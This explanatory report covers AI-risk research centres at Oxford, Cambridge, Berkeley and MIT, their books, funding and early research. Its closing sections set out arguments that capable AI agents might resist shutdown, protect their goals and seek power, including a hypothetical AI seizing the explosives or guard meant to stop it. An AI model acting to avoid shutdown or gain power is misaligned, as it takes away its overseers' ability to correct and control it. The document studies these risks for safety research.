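# University research centres founded by or around authors of AI risk books, 2014–2020

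## The books, their authors and the five university groups

Between 2014 and 2020, five academics published books for general readers on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence or on wider threats to humanity's future. They were the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord at Oxford, the astronomer Martin Rees at Cambridge, the computer scientist Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, and the physicist Max Tegmark at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). All five also founded or worked in university groups that studied these dangers. The groups were the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and a research group led by Tegmark at MIT. Oxford closed its institute in 2024, and the other four groups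 remain.

### Basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Bostrom set out the idea in a 2002 paper. Under this definition, a pandemic that killed a billion people would be an unprecedented catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if it killed no one.

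A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all fields. A chess program does not meet the definition, however well it plays. The word describes only a system's ability, but most of the worry concerns what the system is trying to do.

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Russell explains why this is difficult using what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which a person sets an objective, such as winning a chess game or reaching the airport, and the machine works out actions that achieve it. This worked well enough for a laboratory robot that could only roll around a building, because its programmers could foresee nearly everything that "go to the lift" might lead to. A machine with many more options can satisfy a badly stated objective in ways nobody foresaw. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after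 the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat.

Russell says he first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on his interview with the news site The Information. The field still uses the term, which people take to mean a machine that knows exactly what humans want, and Russell thinks nobody can build one.

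AI governance is research on the institutions, laws and agreements that steer how AI is built and used. It starts from the premise that a company might know how to make a system safe and still skip the work to beat a rival. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the Oxford institute's final report, that staff took up governance once they saw that a technical solution might not be enough, because getting developers to use it was a separate set of problems.

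### The five books

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) is the most abstract of the five. Bostrom argues that an AI's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, so greater ability doesn't guarantee better values, and that nearly any goal gives a capable machine reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. The claim that mattered for researchers was that people need to work out how to control a superintelligence before anyone builds one, because a failed first attempt may leave no chance of a second. Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, called the book highly influential in spreading the idea that such systems might take over the world and destroy humanity.

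Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) takes its title from a classification of living things by what they can redesign. Bacteria can change their bodies and behaviour only by evolving, humans can also learn new behaviour, and "Life 3.0" could redesign its hardware as well. Tegmark describes a dozen futures that might follow superintelligence, from comfortable to dreadful, and argues that human choices made beforehand will determine which one occurs. The part most relevant to research divides alignment into the problems of making a machine learn human goals, adopt them, and keep them as it grows more capable.

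*On the Future* (2018) covers the widest range of subjects. Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, writes about climate, biotechnology, AI and space travel, and worries that a handful of people with modern technology can do harm on a global scale, by accident or on purpose. The Cambridge centre Rees had helped to found also studied AI as one of several subjects.

Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the field's standard model is the mistake. He proposes building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences instead. These machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Of the five books, this one comes closest to a research programme that a computer science student could start work on.

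In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, with AI as the largest single contributor at about one in ten. These are Ord's considered judgements; unlike an insurer's figures, they are not based on a body of data. There is better support for Ord's underlying claim that most of the risk comes from human activity and very little from nature. Ord had worked on this at the Oxford institute with Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall, and in 2019 they used the long survival of humans and related species to set an upper limit on the natural rate of extinction.

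Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003, warning that civilisation had no better than even odds of lasting to 2100. Sandberg is therefore generous in calling *The Precipice*, a later book by a colleague, the first book-length treatment of existential risk for a wide audience.

### The groups and their dates

| Group | University and host | Founded | Founders | Related book | Status in late 2026 |
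|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | *Superintelligence* (2014), *The Precipice* (2020) | Closed 16 April 2024 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge, Institute for Technology and Humanity (since 2023) | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | *On the Future* (2018) | Active; director S.M. Amadae |
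| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge, Institute for Technology and Humanity (since 2023) | 2016 | Huw Price as first head, with money from the Leverhulme Trust | None by its founder | Active; executive director Rachel Adams, academic director Stephen Cave |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Berkeley, computer science | 2016 | Stuart Russell, with colleagues at three universities | *Human Compatible* (2019) | Active; director Stuart Russell |
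| Tegmark's research group | MIT, physics | 2004 at the earliest | Max Tegmark | *Life 3.0* (2017) | Tegmark still a professor at MIT |

At Cambridge, Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, took over the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in July 2023 (CSER 2023). Amadae, a political scientist who works on nuclear war and on AI's effect on how people govern catastrophic risks, followed in March 2025 (Institute for Technology and Humanity, *Sonja Amadae*). The institute's *People* page lists Adams and Cave at the Leverhulme centre. Berkeley's centre has not changed directors. The Bennett School's undated *Stuart Russell* profile still lists Russell as director, ten years after the centre's launch on 29 August 2016 (CHAI, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

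MIT fits the table badly. SCAI's *Max TEGMARK*, a Singapore conference biography, records that Tegmark arrived there in September 2004. That date is a poor guide to when the AI work began, because Tegmark's first quarter-century of research was mainly on cosmology and quantum information. MIT's *Max Tegmark* page now gives the main focus as the "physics of intelligence", which means using methods from physics to understand brains and AI systems. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) still described Tegmark as an MIT professor in September 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark founded and chairs, is a non-profit outside the university, though readers often confuse it with the MIT group.

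The centres mostly came before the popular books. Bostrom's institute was nine years old when *Superintelligence* appeared and fifteen when Ord published *The Precipice*. Rees helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk six years before *On the Future*, and Russell's center opened three years before *Human Compatible*. Rees is a partial exception if one counts his earlier book *Our Final Century*, which came out nine years before the Cambridge centre was founded.

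*Superintelligence* may still have helped centres led by other people. The Leverhulme centre and the Berkeley center both opened two years after it was published, and Sandberg reports that the Oxford institute's income rose substantially after the book's success. The timing proves little about Berkeley, though. Russell had already given the keynote address at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that the Oxford institute hosted in September 2013, so his interest in associating with these philosophers predated the book.

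That conference is one of many links between the groups. Bostrom and Tegmark published a paper in *Nature* in 2005 on how to put a limit on the chance of a doomsday catastrophe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at the Oxford institute, became founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. That centre gave rise to the Leverhulme centre, in which Russell and the Oxford institute both took part. This shared history makes the five groups a poor natural experiment, because when two of them turned to the same topic or won money from the same donor, they often did not do so independently.

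### How *Superintelligence* began

Oxford is the best-documented case of a book growing out of a centre. The Future of Humanity Institute began with work outside AI. Its first large project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs or devices that might improve memory and attention. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom hired three researchers at the start, including Sandberg. They had to publish papers that other academics would recognise, and Sandberg says they did some of that work mainly to pay the bills.

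The institute was also interested in catastrophic risk. In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published an edited volume, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and the institute held a conference on the same subject, with AI as one of several topics. In 2009 Bostrom started writing a book about existential risk in general, with one chapter planned on AI. Sandberg remembers that this chapter soon outgrew the plan, because the problem of machines that might improve themselves turned out to be deeper and broader than anyone there had expected. The chapter became a research project and, after five years, the book *Superintelligence*.

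The institute's work shifted towards AI while the book was being written. A study group discussed the drafts and wrote papers based on those discussions. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference devoted to AI. An early version of the book circulated among the guests, and Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a talk. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to do technical work on AI safety. By then it was winding down its enhancement research, because staff had come to expect less from it than from work on AI and catastrophic risk.

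Sandberg, who was there throughout, warns that the history "will not be unbiased". He also notes that members had talked about AI as an existential risk for years before 2009, so the story of the runaway chapter explains when the institute made AI a main research subject better than it explains why anyone cared. Even so, the dates of the conferences and appointments fit the story. The institute gave Bostrom time and colleagues willing to argue over a single chapter for five years, both of which a lecturer with a full teaching load would have struggled to find.

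### Centres and departments

Departments and centres differ in ways that greatly affect who can do this research and for how long. A department is a permanent part of a university that teaches degree courses and usually decides which doctoral students to admit. (Oxford calls its philosophy department a faculty.) Departments also hold the permanent posts, which are tenured professorships in the United States and open-ended contracts in Britain. Tuition fees and other general income pay for most of these posts, so a professor's salary does not depend on winning any particular grant.

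The founding team of Russell's centre at Berkeley included a cognitive scientist, Tom Griffiths, and computer scientists from Cornell and the University of Michigan, a mix that no single department would have hired. Existential risk needed this kind of centre more than most subjects did. Sandberg observes that academic funders like topics with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and in 2005 existential risk had none of these.

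A centre usually depends on a department for its formal powers. The university legally employs everyone in both, but the department commonly handles the centre's contracts and accounts. At Oxford, faculty members from outside the institute sat on the panels that chose its researchers, and its grants came through the Faculty of Philosophy. That dependence proved decisive when the faculty later froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. The institute also had no doctoral programme of its own, but from 2018 it gave scholarships to students taking Oxford doctorates in subjects as far apart as law and zoology.

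Most centre staff are also paid from fixed-term grants or gifts, without a permanent commitment from the university. If a donor pays for a researcher for three years, the contract normally runs for three years, and the post then ends unless the director has found more money. Oxford set up the Future of Humanity Institute for an initial three years, and it lasted nineteen. Junior posts can be much shorter. In 2025 an advertisement on the graduate jobs site Bright Network offered a part-time research assistantship at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk for twelve months "in the first instance", and listed grant-writing among the skills the assistant would practise.

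The surviving groups differ in how well they are protected against a loss of funding. CHAI's *Our Research* page describes the Berkeley center as part of the university's computer science department, and Russell holds a named chair in engineering. If the center lost all its grants, he would still have a salary and could supervise doctoral students. The same is true of Tegmark in physics at MIT.

Cambridge is harder to classify. Amadae's profile describes the director as a tenured political scientist at the University of Helsinki, so the director's job security may come from that post. But since November 2023, both Cambridge centres have belonged to the new Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with a third centre, on human-inspired AI. This institute runs master's and doctoral programmes, which the Oxford institute never had.

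## How donations became university research posts

### Oxford's first ten years

The Future of Humanity Institute began with money from James Martin, a British author and technology consultant who also funded the interdisciplinary school at Oxford that became the Oxford Martin School. Sandberg puts the school's first grant to the institute, including extensions, at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or a little under £190,000 a year. This did not cover everything, so the staff also applied for research grants.

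A gift for general support lets researchers choose their own questions and change them. A research grant usually pays for a project that the applicants have described in advance, and they must produce agreed outputs, called deliverables. The institute's European Union project on human enhancement was funded by such a grant. Sandberg recalls that the staff tried to produce the deliverables while protecting some time for the questions they really cared about.

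Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books, though Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have been done to fulfil grants. One member complained online that, without enough private donations, the institute had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work. The member worried that donors would then see this work as a reason not to give.

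The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for research on catastrophe models. Insurers relied on the same few models, and Amlin wanted to know whether a shared error could cause many insurers to fail at once. The institute produced a scoring system for this risk in 2015. Sandberg calls the research useful but "not a natural fit", and the institute later handed it to another Oxford group.

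Other money from these years was easier to use for AI. The Martin School gave a further £1.2 million for 2012–2014 to study long-range technological change, a subject broad enough to include superintelligence, and a private donor added £225,000. Sandberg also counts £760,000 in gifts from individuals before 2016. By his breakdown, the Martin School supplied about 60% of the institute's funding from 2005 to 2016, and Amlin and private donors about 20% each. Those shares add up to about 100% without the European Union project or the awards the institute won in 2015, so they are a better guide to its main backers than to its total income.

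### Elon Musk's gift and the 2015 grant round

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, funded by Jaan Tallinn, and published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Musk then gave the institute $10 million for such research. Musk was already an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as CSER (2015) noted when it welcomed the gift. In the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Musk says he made the donation because leading AI researchers had said that safety was important and he agreed with them.

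The institute set aside about $6 million for a first round of grants. The call for proposals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, offered roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for research projects of up to three years, and $500,000 to $2 million for a centre on AI policy. Work that only made AI more capable was ineligible. The organisers also wanted to fund research that was too speculative or long-term for the usual American public funders, such as the National Science Foundation.

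Applicants for project grants sent a summary of 300 to 500 words by 1 March, and a panel invited the more promising applicants to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, and a second panel then ranked them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), some 300 researchers and groups asked for $105 million in total, about fifteen times what was available.

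Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the largest private funder of this research, followed the process closely. One of its programme officers read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that good proposals would go unfunded, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

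Open Philanthropy's extra money also solved an accounting problem. Musk's terms required the institute to pay out $2 million in each of three years. A one-year project would use only the first year's money, so the institute could not spend its whole budget if it funded any short projects. Open Philanthropy's contribution had no such limit, and its staff also helped persuade a number of applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

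The institute chose 37 winners. It has given totals of about $7 million, $7.1 million and $6.5 million, while the individual awards in its annual report add up to $6.7 million. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI strategy. Russell received the largest of the 32 project grants, $342,727 for work on "value alignment". Owain Evans at Oxford won $227,212 to study how a machine could infer people's preferences from their choices when they plan badly or procrastinate. Owen Cotton-Barratt, also at Oxford, won $119,670 to model which kinds of AI safety work should be funded first.

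Those four awards made up about a third of the total. The rest went to a wide range of researchers, including Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon, who wanted AI systems to explain their decisions, and Michael Webb at Stanford, who studied the economics of automation. No award went to MIT, Tegmark's university. Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute, which gave the awards.

Winners could spend the money on students and postdoctoral researchers, or on buying a professor out of teaching. The university could keep no more than 15% for overhead (buildings and administration), far less than American research universities usually charge. Some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their university themselves. One of the smaller awards, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, Katja Grace's project on forecasting AI, which applied through a non-profit and had no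 university backing. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the award, together with $8,700 from the Oxford institute, would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the choices but thought the process had lost some good applicants. The organisers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which pushed budgets down, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two stages. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was one reason why deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was under-represented among the winners. This matters more in hindsight because nearly every leading AI system since then has been built on deep learning.

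### Ten years of funding for Cambridge

The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, made the longest commitment of the period. In December 2015 it awarded Cambridge £10 million, then about $15 million, over ten years for a new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had developed the proposal. The new centre had a broader remit, covering autonomous weapons and other near-term subjects as well as the possibility of machines more intelligent than people.

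In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), the older centre's executive director, expected the grant to create about ten postdoctoral posts across Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The grant averaged £1 million a year, which is modest for four universities. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought its ten-year length mattered more, because talented people could begin to expect lasting careers in the subject, and the centre planned to find longer-term funding before the grant ended. A doctoral student who started in 2017 could finish in time to apply for a post at the same centre.

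The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk started with private gifts, including some from Tallinn, its co-founder. These sums are less well documented than the gifts to Oxford. The centre also shared in the $1.5 million award to Bostrom in 2015, and by the end of that year it was planning to hire a postdoctoral researcher on AI policy.

### Open Philanthropy's bet on Berkeley

Russell had some money for this research before the Berkeley center opened. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* lists $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust over ten years, Russell's award of about $340,000 from the 2015 grant round, and about $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research. These funds paid for Russell's research and students, and most of the money was already committed. In a statement to Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*,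 Russell said the work these awards had funded was already producing "surprising new ideas".

Russell would not have announced a center without substantial new money. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy provided $5,555,550 over five years, an average of $1.1 million a year. This was well short of Russell's plan. He estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy did not wait for the agency's decision, because it was months away and the awards were very competitive.

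Open Philanthropy funded a center because it expected one to do things that separate project grants could not. Researchers curious about AI safety would have somewhere to learn about it and people to discuss it with, and some might then make it their career. Those already committed could spend more of their time on it. A well-funded center at a major university would also help establish the subject as a normal part of AI research. Open Philanthropy thought Russell was unusually well placed to lead one because it knew of no equally senior mainstream academic more focused on the risks it cared about.

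Open Philanthropy supported this with its own unfinished study of how donors build academic fields, which suggested that new centres were very common in successful efforts. This is only limited evidence that the centres caused the success, because donors may also have founded centres in most of the fields that failed to grow. To find out, Open Philanthropy would have needed to study the failures too.

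Open Philanthropy also wrote down a forecast, which few donors do. It gave a 50% chance that, two years later, the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the center had a reasonably good reputation in the field.

The grant page does not give a result, so it is unclear whether the forecast came true. It looks doubtful that the center met the spending condition. Spread evenly, the new grant, the Leverhulme money and the Future of Life Institute award come to roughly $1.4 million a year, and adding the whole DARPA sum would raise that only to about $1.7 million. The center could still have passed $2 million by spending its main grant quickly or finding other donors. It seems more likely to have met the reputation condition, because Open Philanthropy later renewed its support at about twice the annual rate.

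That renewal was worth $11,955,246 over five years. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the money Open Philanthropy directs, describes the grant's purpose in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* as expanding research and student training. A smaller grant in 2019, between the two large ones, provided $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The three grants total $17.7 million.

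EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists philanthropic donations to the center up to June 2022: over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy supplied about 95% of the listed total, so the center could have lost most of its budget if Open Philanthropy had stopped funding it.

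Some funding for the center did not go through the university. Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate non-profit, to hire machine learning engineers for the center's projects, after professors and students said they needed more engineering support. It later gave the non-profit $500,000 over two years to pay the center's interns and buy them software and computing time. An outside employer can hire people for a few months without creating a university post.

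### Oxford's large grants

By early 2017 the Oxford institute ran on about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants. The European Research Council had awarded it €2 million to study how people should make decisions under deep uncertainty, when trying to avoid every possible danger doesn't help them choose. The subject suited the institute much better than insurance models had. But such grants arrive irregularly, and a director cannot promise someone a job before a committee awards the money.

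Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1,620,452 in general support (Open Philanthropy 2017). The institute planned to put £1 million of this into its reserves, which would raise them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, a little over a year's spending. The larger reserves would let it offer someone a post before hearing about a grant application, or keep a researcher employed between grants. The rest was for new junior staff. An earlier grant had helped the institute hire a specialist in biological risks.

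Open Philanthropy had reservations. Its investigator, Nick Beckstead, thought that much of the institute's most important work came from Bostrom. Bostrom's research already had funding, so Beckstead thought more money might bring less than proportionate returns. Junior researchers also had little supervision. The institute's knowledge of machine learning was limited, though Beckstead expected recent hires to help.

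A much larger award followed in 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* describes a package of up to £13,428,434 over three years, the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The biggest parts were for training early-career researchers and for attracting and keeping staff in biosecurity and AI governance. The donors committed £6 million at once and reserved the rest for recruitment, according to Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). The money would pay for the Research Scholars Programme until 2021 and fully fund up to eight graduate students.

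Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's money as unrestricted, which is only partly right for this award. Researchers had great freedom over what to study and did not have to produce a fixed list of papers for the donor. But more than half of the money depended on the institute hiring people, and when the faculty later restricted hiring, much of the award went unspent.

Open Philanthropy continued to fund junior posts at the institute, with grants including $939,263 for doctoral places, $1,586,224 for research scholars and, in 2021, another $3,121,861 for research scholars over two years. It also gave $400,000 towards administrative costs, through the charity Effective Ventures Foundation UK instead of the university.

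### Whether the books brought in money

Oxford is the best test because its funding can be compared before and after *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. The table divides each large grant evenly over its planned duration, although actual spending is rarely that even.

| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | James Martin, through his school | £1.3m | 2006–2012 | £0.19m |
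| Oxford | Oxford Martin School, second grant | £1.2m | 2012–2014 | £0.4m |
| Oxford | Amlin | £0.9m | 2013–2016 | £0.2m |
| Oxford | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13.4m | Three years from 2018 | Up to £4.5m |
| Cambridge and partners | Leverhulme Trust | £10m | Ten years from 2016 | £1m |
| Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | $5.6m | Five years from 2016 | $1.1m |
| Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | $12.0m | Five years from 2021 | $2.4m |

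The institute's income was growing before the book was published. In 2013 and 2014 the Martin School, its private co-donor and Amlin together paid about £700,000 a year, more than three times what Martin's first grant had provided. By early 2017 total income was about £1 million a year. A much larger increase came in 2018, four years after publication.

People close to the funding credited *Superintelligence*. Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) linked the institute's growth to the book and noted that Musk and Bill Gates had endorsed it. Beckstead called the book the institute's most significant output so far and thought it had raised awareness of the risks, but he had once worked at the institute and so knew about it independently of the book. Musk publicly cited the researchers' letter as his reason for giving the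 $10 million.

The book probably made it easier for rich people and their advisers to take the subject seriously. It is impossible to say how much money followed from that, because AI was improving quickly in the same years. The wealth behind effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, was also growing quickly, and Open Philanthropy valued the institute partly for its ties to that movement.

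The other books support the idea even less. Berkeley received its founding grant before *Human Compatible* was published. The larger renewal came after the book, but Open Philanthropy cited the center's research and training as the reasons for it. The Leverhulme Trust made its grant in response to a proposal submitted under an open call. *The Precipice* could hardly have helped Oxford raise money, since it came out in 2020, the year the faculty began to freeze the institute's fundraising.

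### Funding in 2026

The two longest grants to the surviving centres are due to end around 2026. Leverhulme's grant to the Cambridge centre lasts ten years, counted from the centre's opening in 2016. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant to Berkeley lasts five years, unless Open Philanthropy extended the term when it changed the amount in April 2024.

Newer private money at Berkeley has gone to individual laboratories as well as the center. Open Philanthropy gave $775,000 to the laboratory of Anca Dragan, one of the center's founding investigators, in a grant that Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* dates to February 2025. It also awarded $2,587,634 over three years for computing at the laboratory of Jacob Steinhardt, another Berkeley professor. Steinhardt had won $88,050 in the 2015 round, while at Stanford, to run a summer programme. The computing grant is nearly half the amount Open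 Philanthropy gave to launch the center, and reflects how expensive experiments on modern AI systems have become.

The same donor now backs researchers with no link to the five groups, so computer scientists no longer have to join a specialised centre to get this kind of support. In December 2025, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it gave $412,500 over two years to a team led by Pascal Poupart at the University of Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi at Carleton University, both in Canada, for work on making AI systems safer (University of Waterloo, *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025).

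Public funding has grown too. In the early years it came in scattered awards, such as the European Research Council's €2 million to Oxford and DARPA's $280,000 to Russell. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, worth up to $20 million, with Open Philanthropy as a partner. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project with £15 million for outside researchers, part of it from companies and charities. Each British programme was larger than the record gift to Oxford's philosophy faculty, but universities and other groups had to compete for the money project by project.

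## Oxford's research: from arguments about superintelligence to technical safety and governance

The Oxford institute's first work on AI was philosophical, because in 2010 no machine was capable enough to test concerns about superintelligence. Over the next decade, its staff expressed parts of the argument mathematically, ran experiments on trained systems and advised governments. Much of this work builds on two claims that Bostrom published two years before *Superintelligence*.

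### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence, he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not wisdom or good character. On this view, a highly intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal.

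The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that a machine could be superb at planning yet lack whatever faculty it would need to understand moral facts, even if such facts exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them. He is replying to many people's objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and do it. Armstrong later defended a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. According to the abstract in *Arguing orthogonality published form*, he argued that people who could build human-level AI could give it an extremely broad range of goals, and the same is true of any superintelligence they could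 build, directly or indirectly.

A more troublesome objection came from Vincent Müller, who had run several of the institute's AI conferences. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the orthogonality thesis under Bostrom's definition of intelligence, but say that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, they argue, a machine would need the general intelligence that people have, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and change them. The thesis is plausible only for the narrower ability to achieve a given goal. A chess program has plenty of that ability, but it has no information about the world beyond the board and poses no threat.

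Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that a machine could reflect on its goal and still keep it. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its original goal. Häggström allows for odd exceptions, such as a more powerful AI that offers the machine 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips to change its goal and threatens to destroy it if it refuses.

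This reply works well for a machine with one fixed goal behind every decision, but it is less convincing for systems whose goals are a messy by-product of training. Häggström also leaves open some questions about moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

Bostrom adds the instrumental convergence thesis to explain why even a sand-counting machine might be dangerous. The thesis is that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008.

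Even a modest goal could lead an agent to use a large amount of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

The main objection is that agents do not pursue everything that would be useful to them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. He finds that a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards preserving its desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, greater intelligence, technology or resources.

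Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people want money but don't rob banks, because they also care about other things. Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, since a model can give the right answer in conversation but behave differently when carrying out a task.

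Defenders of the thesis have used mathematics to support it. Alexander Turner and colleagues defined the power of a situation as its average value across many possible reward functions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) summarises their finding that, in a wide class of environments, the best strategies for randomly chosen rewards tend to lead to high-power situations.

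Tarsney (2025) reached a more qualified conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Power is useful for most goals, but it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which are the agents Bostrom was worried about. It may therefore be strongest in the extreme case but a poor guide to ordinary AI systems.

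Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the claim that agents will protect their goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that agents don't have to do so to be rational in choosing means to their ends.

### Making a machine indifferent to its off switch

If machines might protect themselves, researchers need a way to build one that will not resist being switched off. Armstrong had proposed a method in *Utility indifference* (2010), the year before the institute hired him. He imagines an AI that may turn against people, and a guard who will blow it up if it does. A clever AI would first take control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong wanted to remove its reason for doing so without having to understand the rest of its goals.

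His method changes the AI's utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Suppose a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, sets off the explosives if the result is 1 and does nothing if the result is 0. Call the original utility function u. For a given history up to X, let U₁ and U₀ be the average utility in each case. Wherever X = 1, the new function is

v = u − U₁ + U₀

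and everywhere else it is the same as u. If an explosion is worth 0 to the AI on average and no explosion is worth 10, the formula adds 10 to every outcome with an explosion. Both results of X are now worth 10 on average, so the AI gains nothing by making the explosion less likely.

Armstrong saw several ways this could fail. If the AI learned in advance that X could not be 0, the correction would require dividing zero by zero. An AI that redesigned itself might also drop the correction, and he warned that preserving it would take great care. An indifferent AI also has no reason to maintain the detonator.

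Daniel Dewey had proposed a different approach in 2011, before he joined the institute. His agents would start out unsure which utility function was right and learn about it from experience. Russell's group at Berkeley later built much of its research on a similar idea.

### Safely interruptible agents

Armstrong's formula deals with a single event, but people may need to stop a robot many times while it is learning, and it could learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, addresses this problem in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Orseau worked at Google DeepMind, so the paper was also an early collaboration between the institute and a company.

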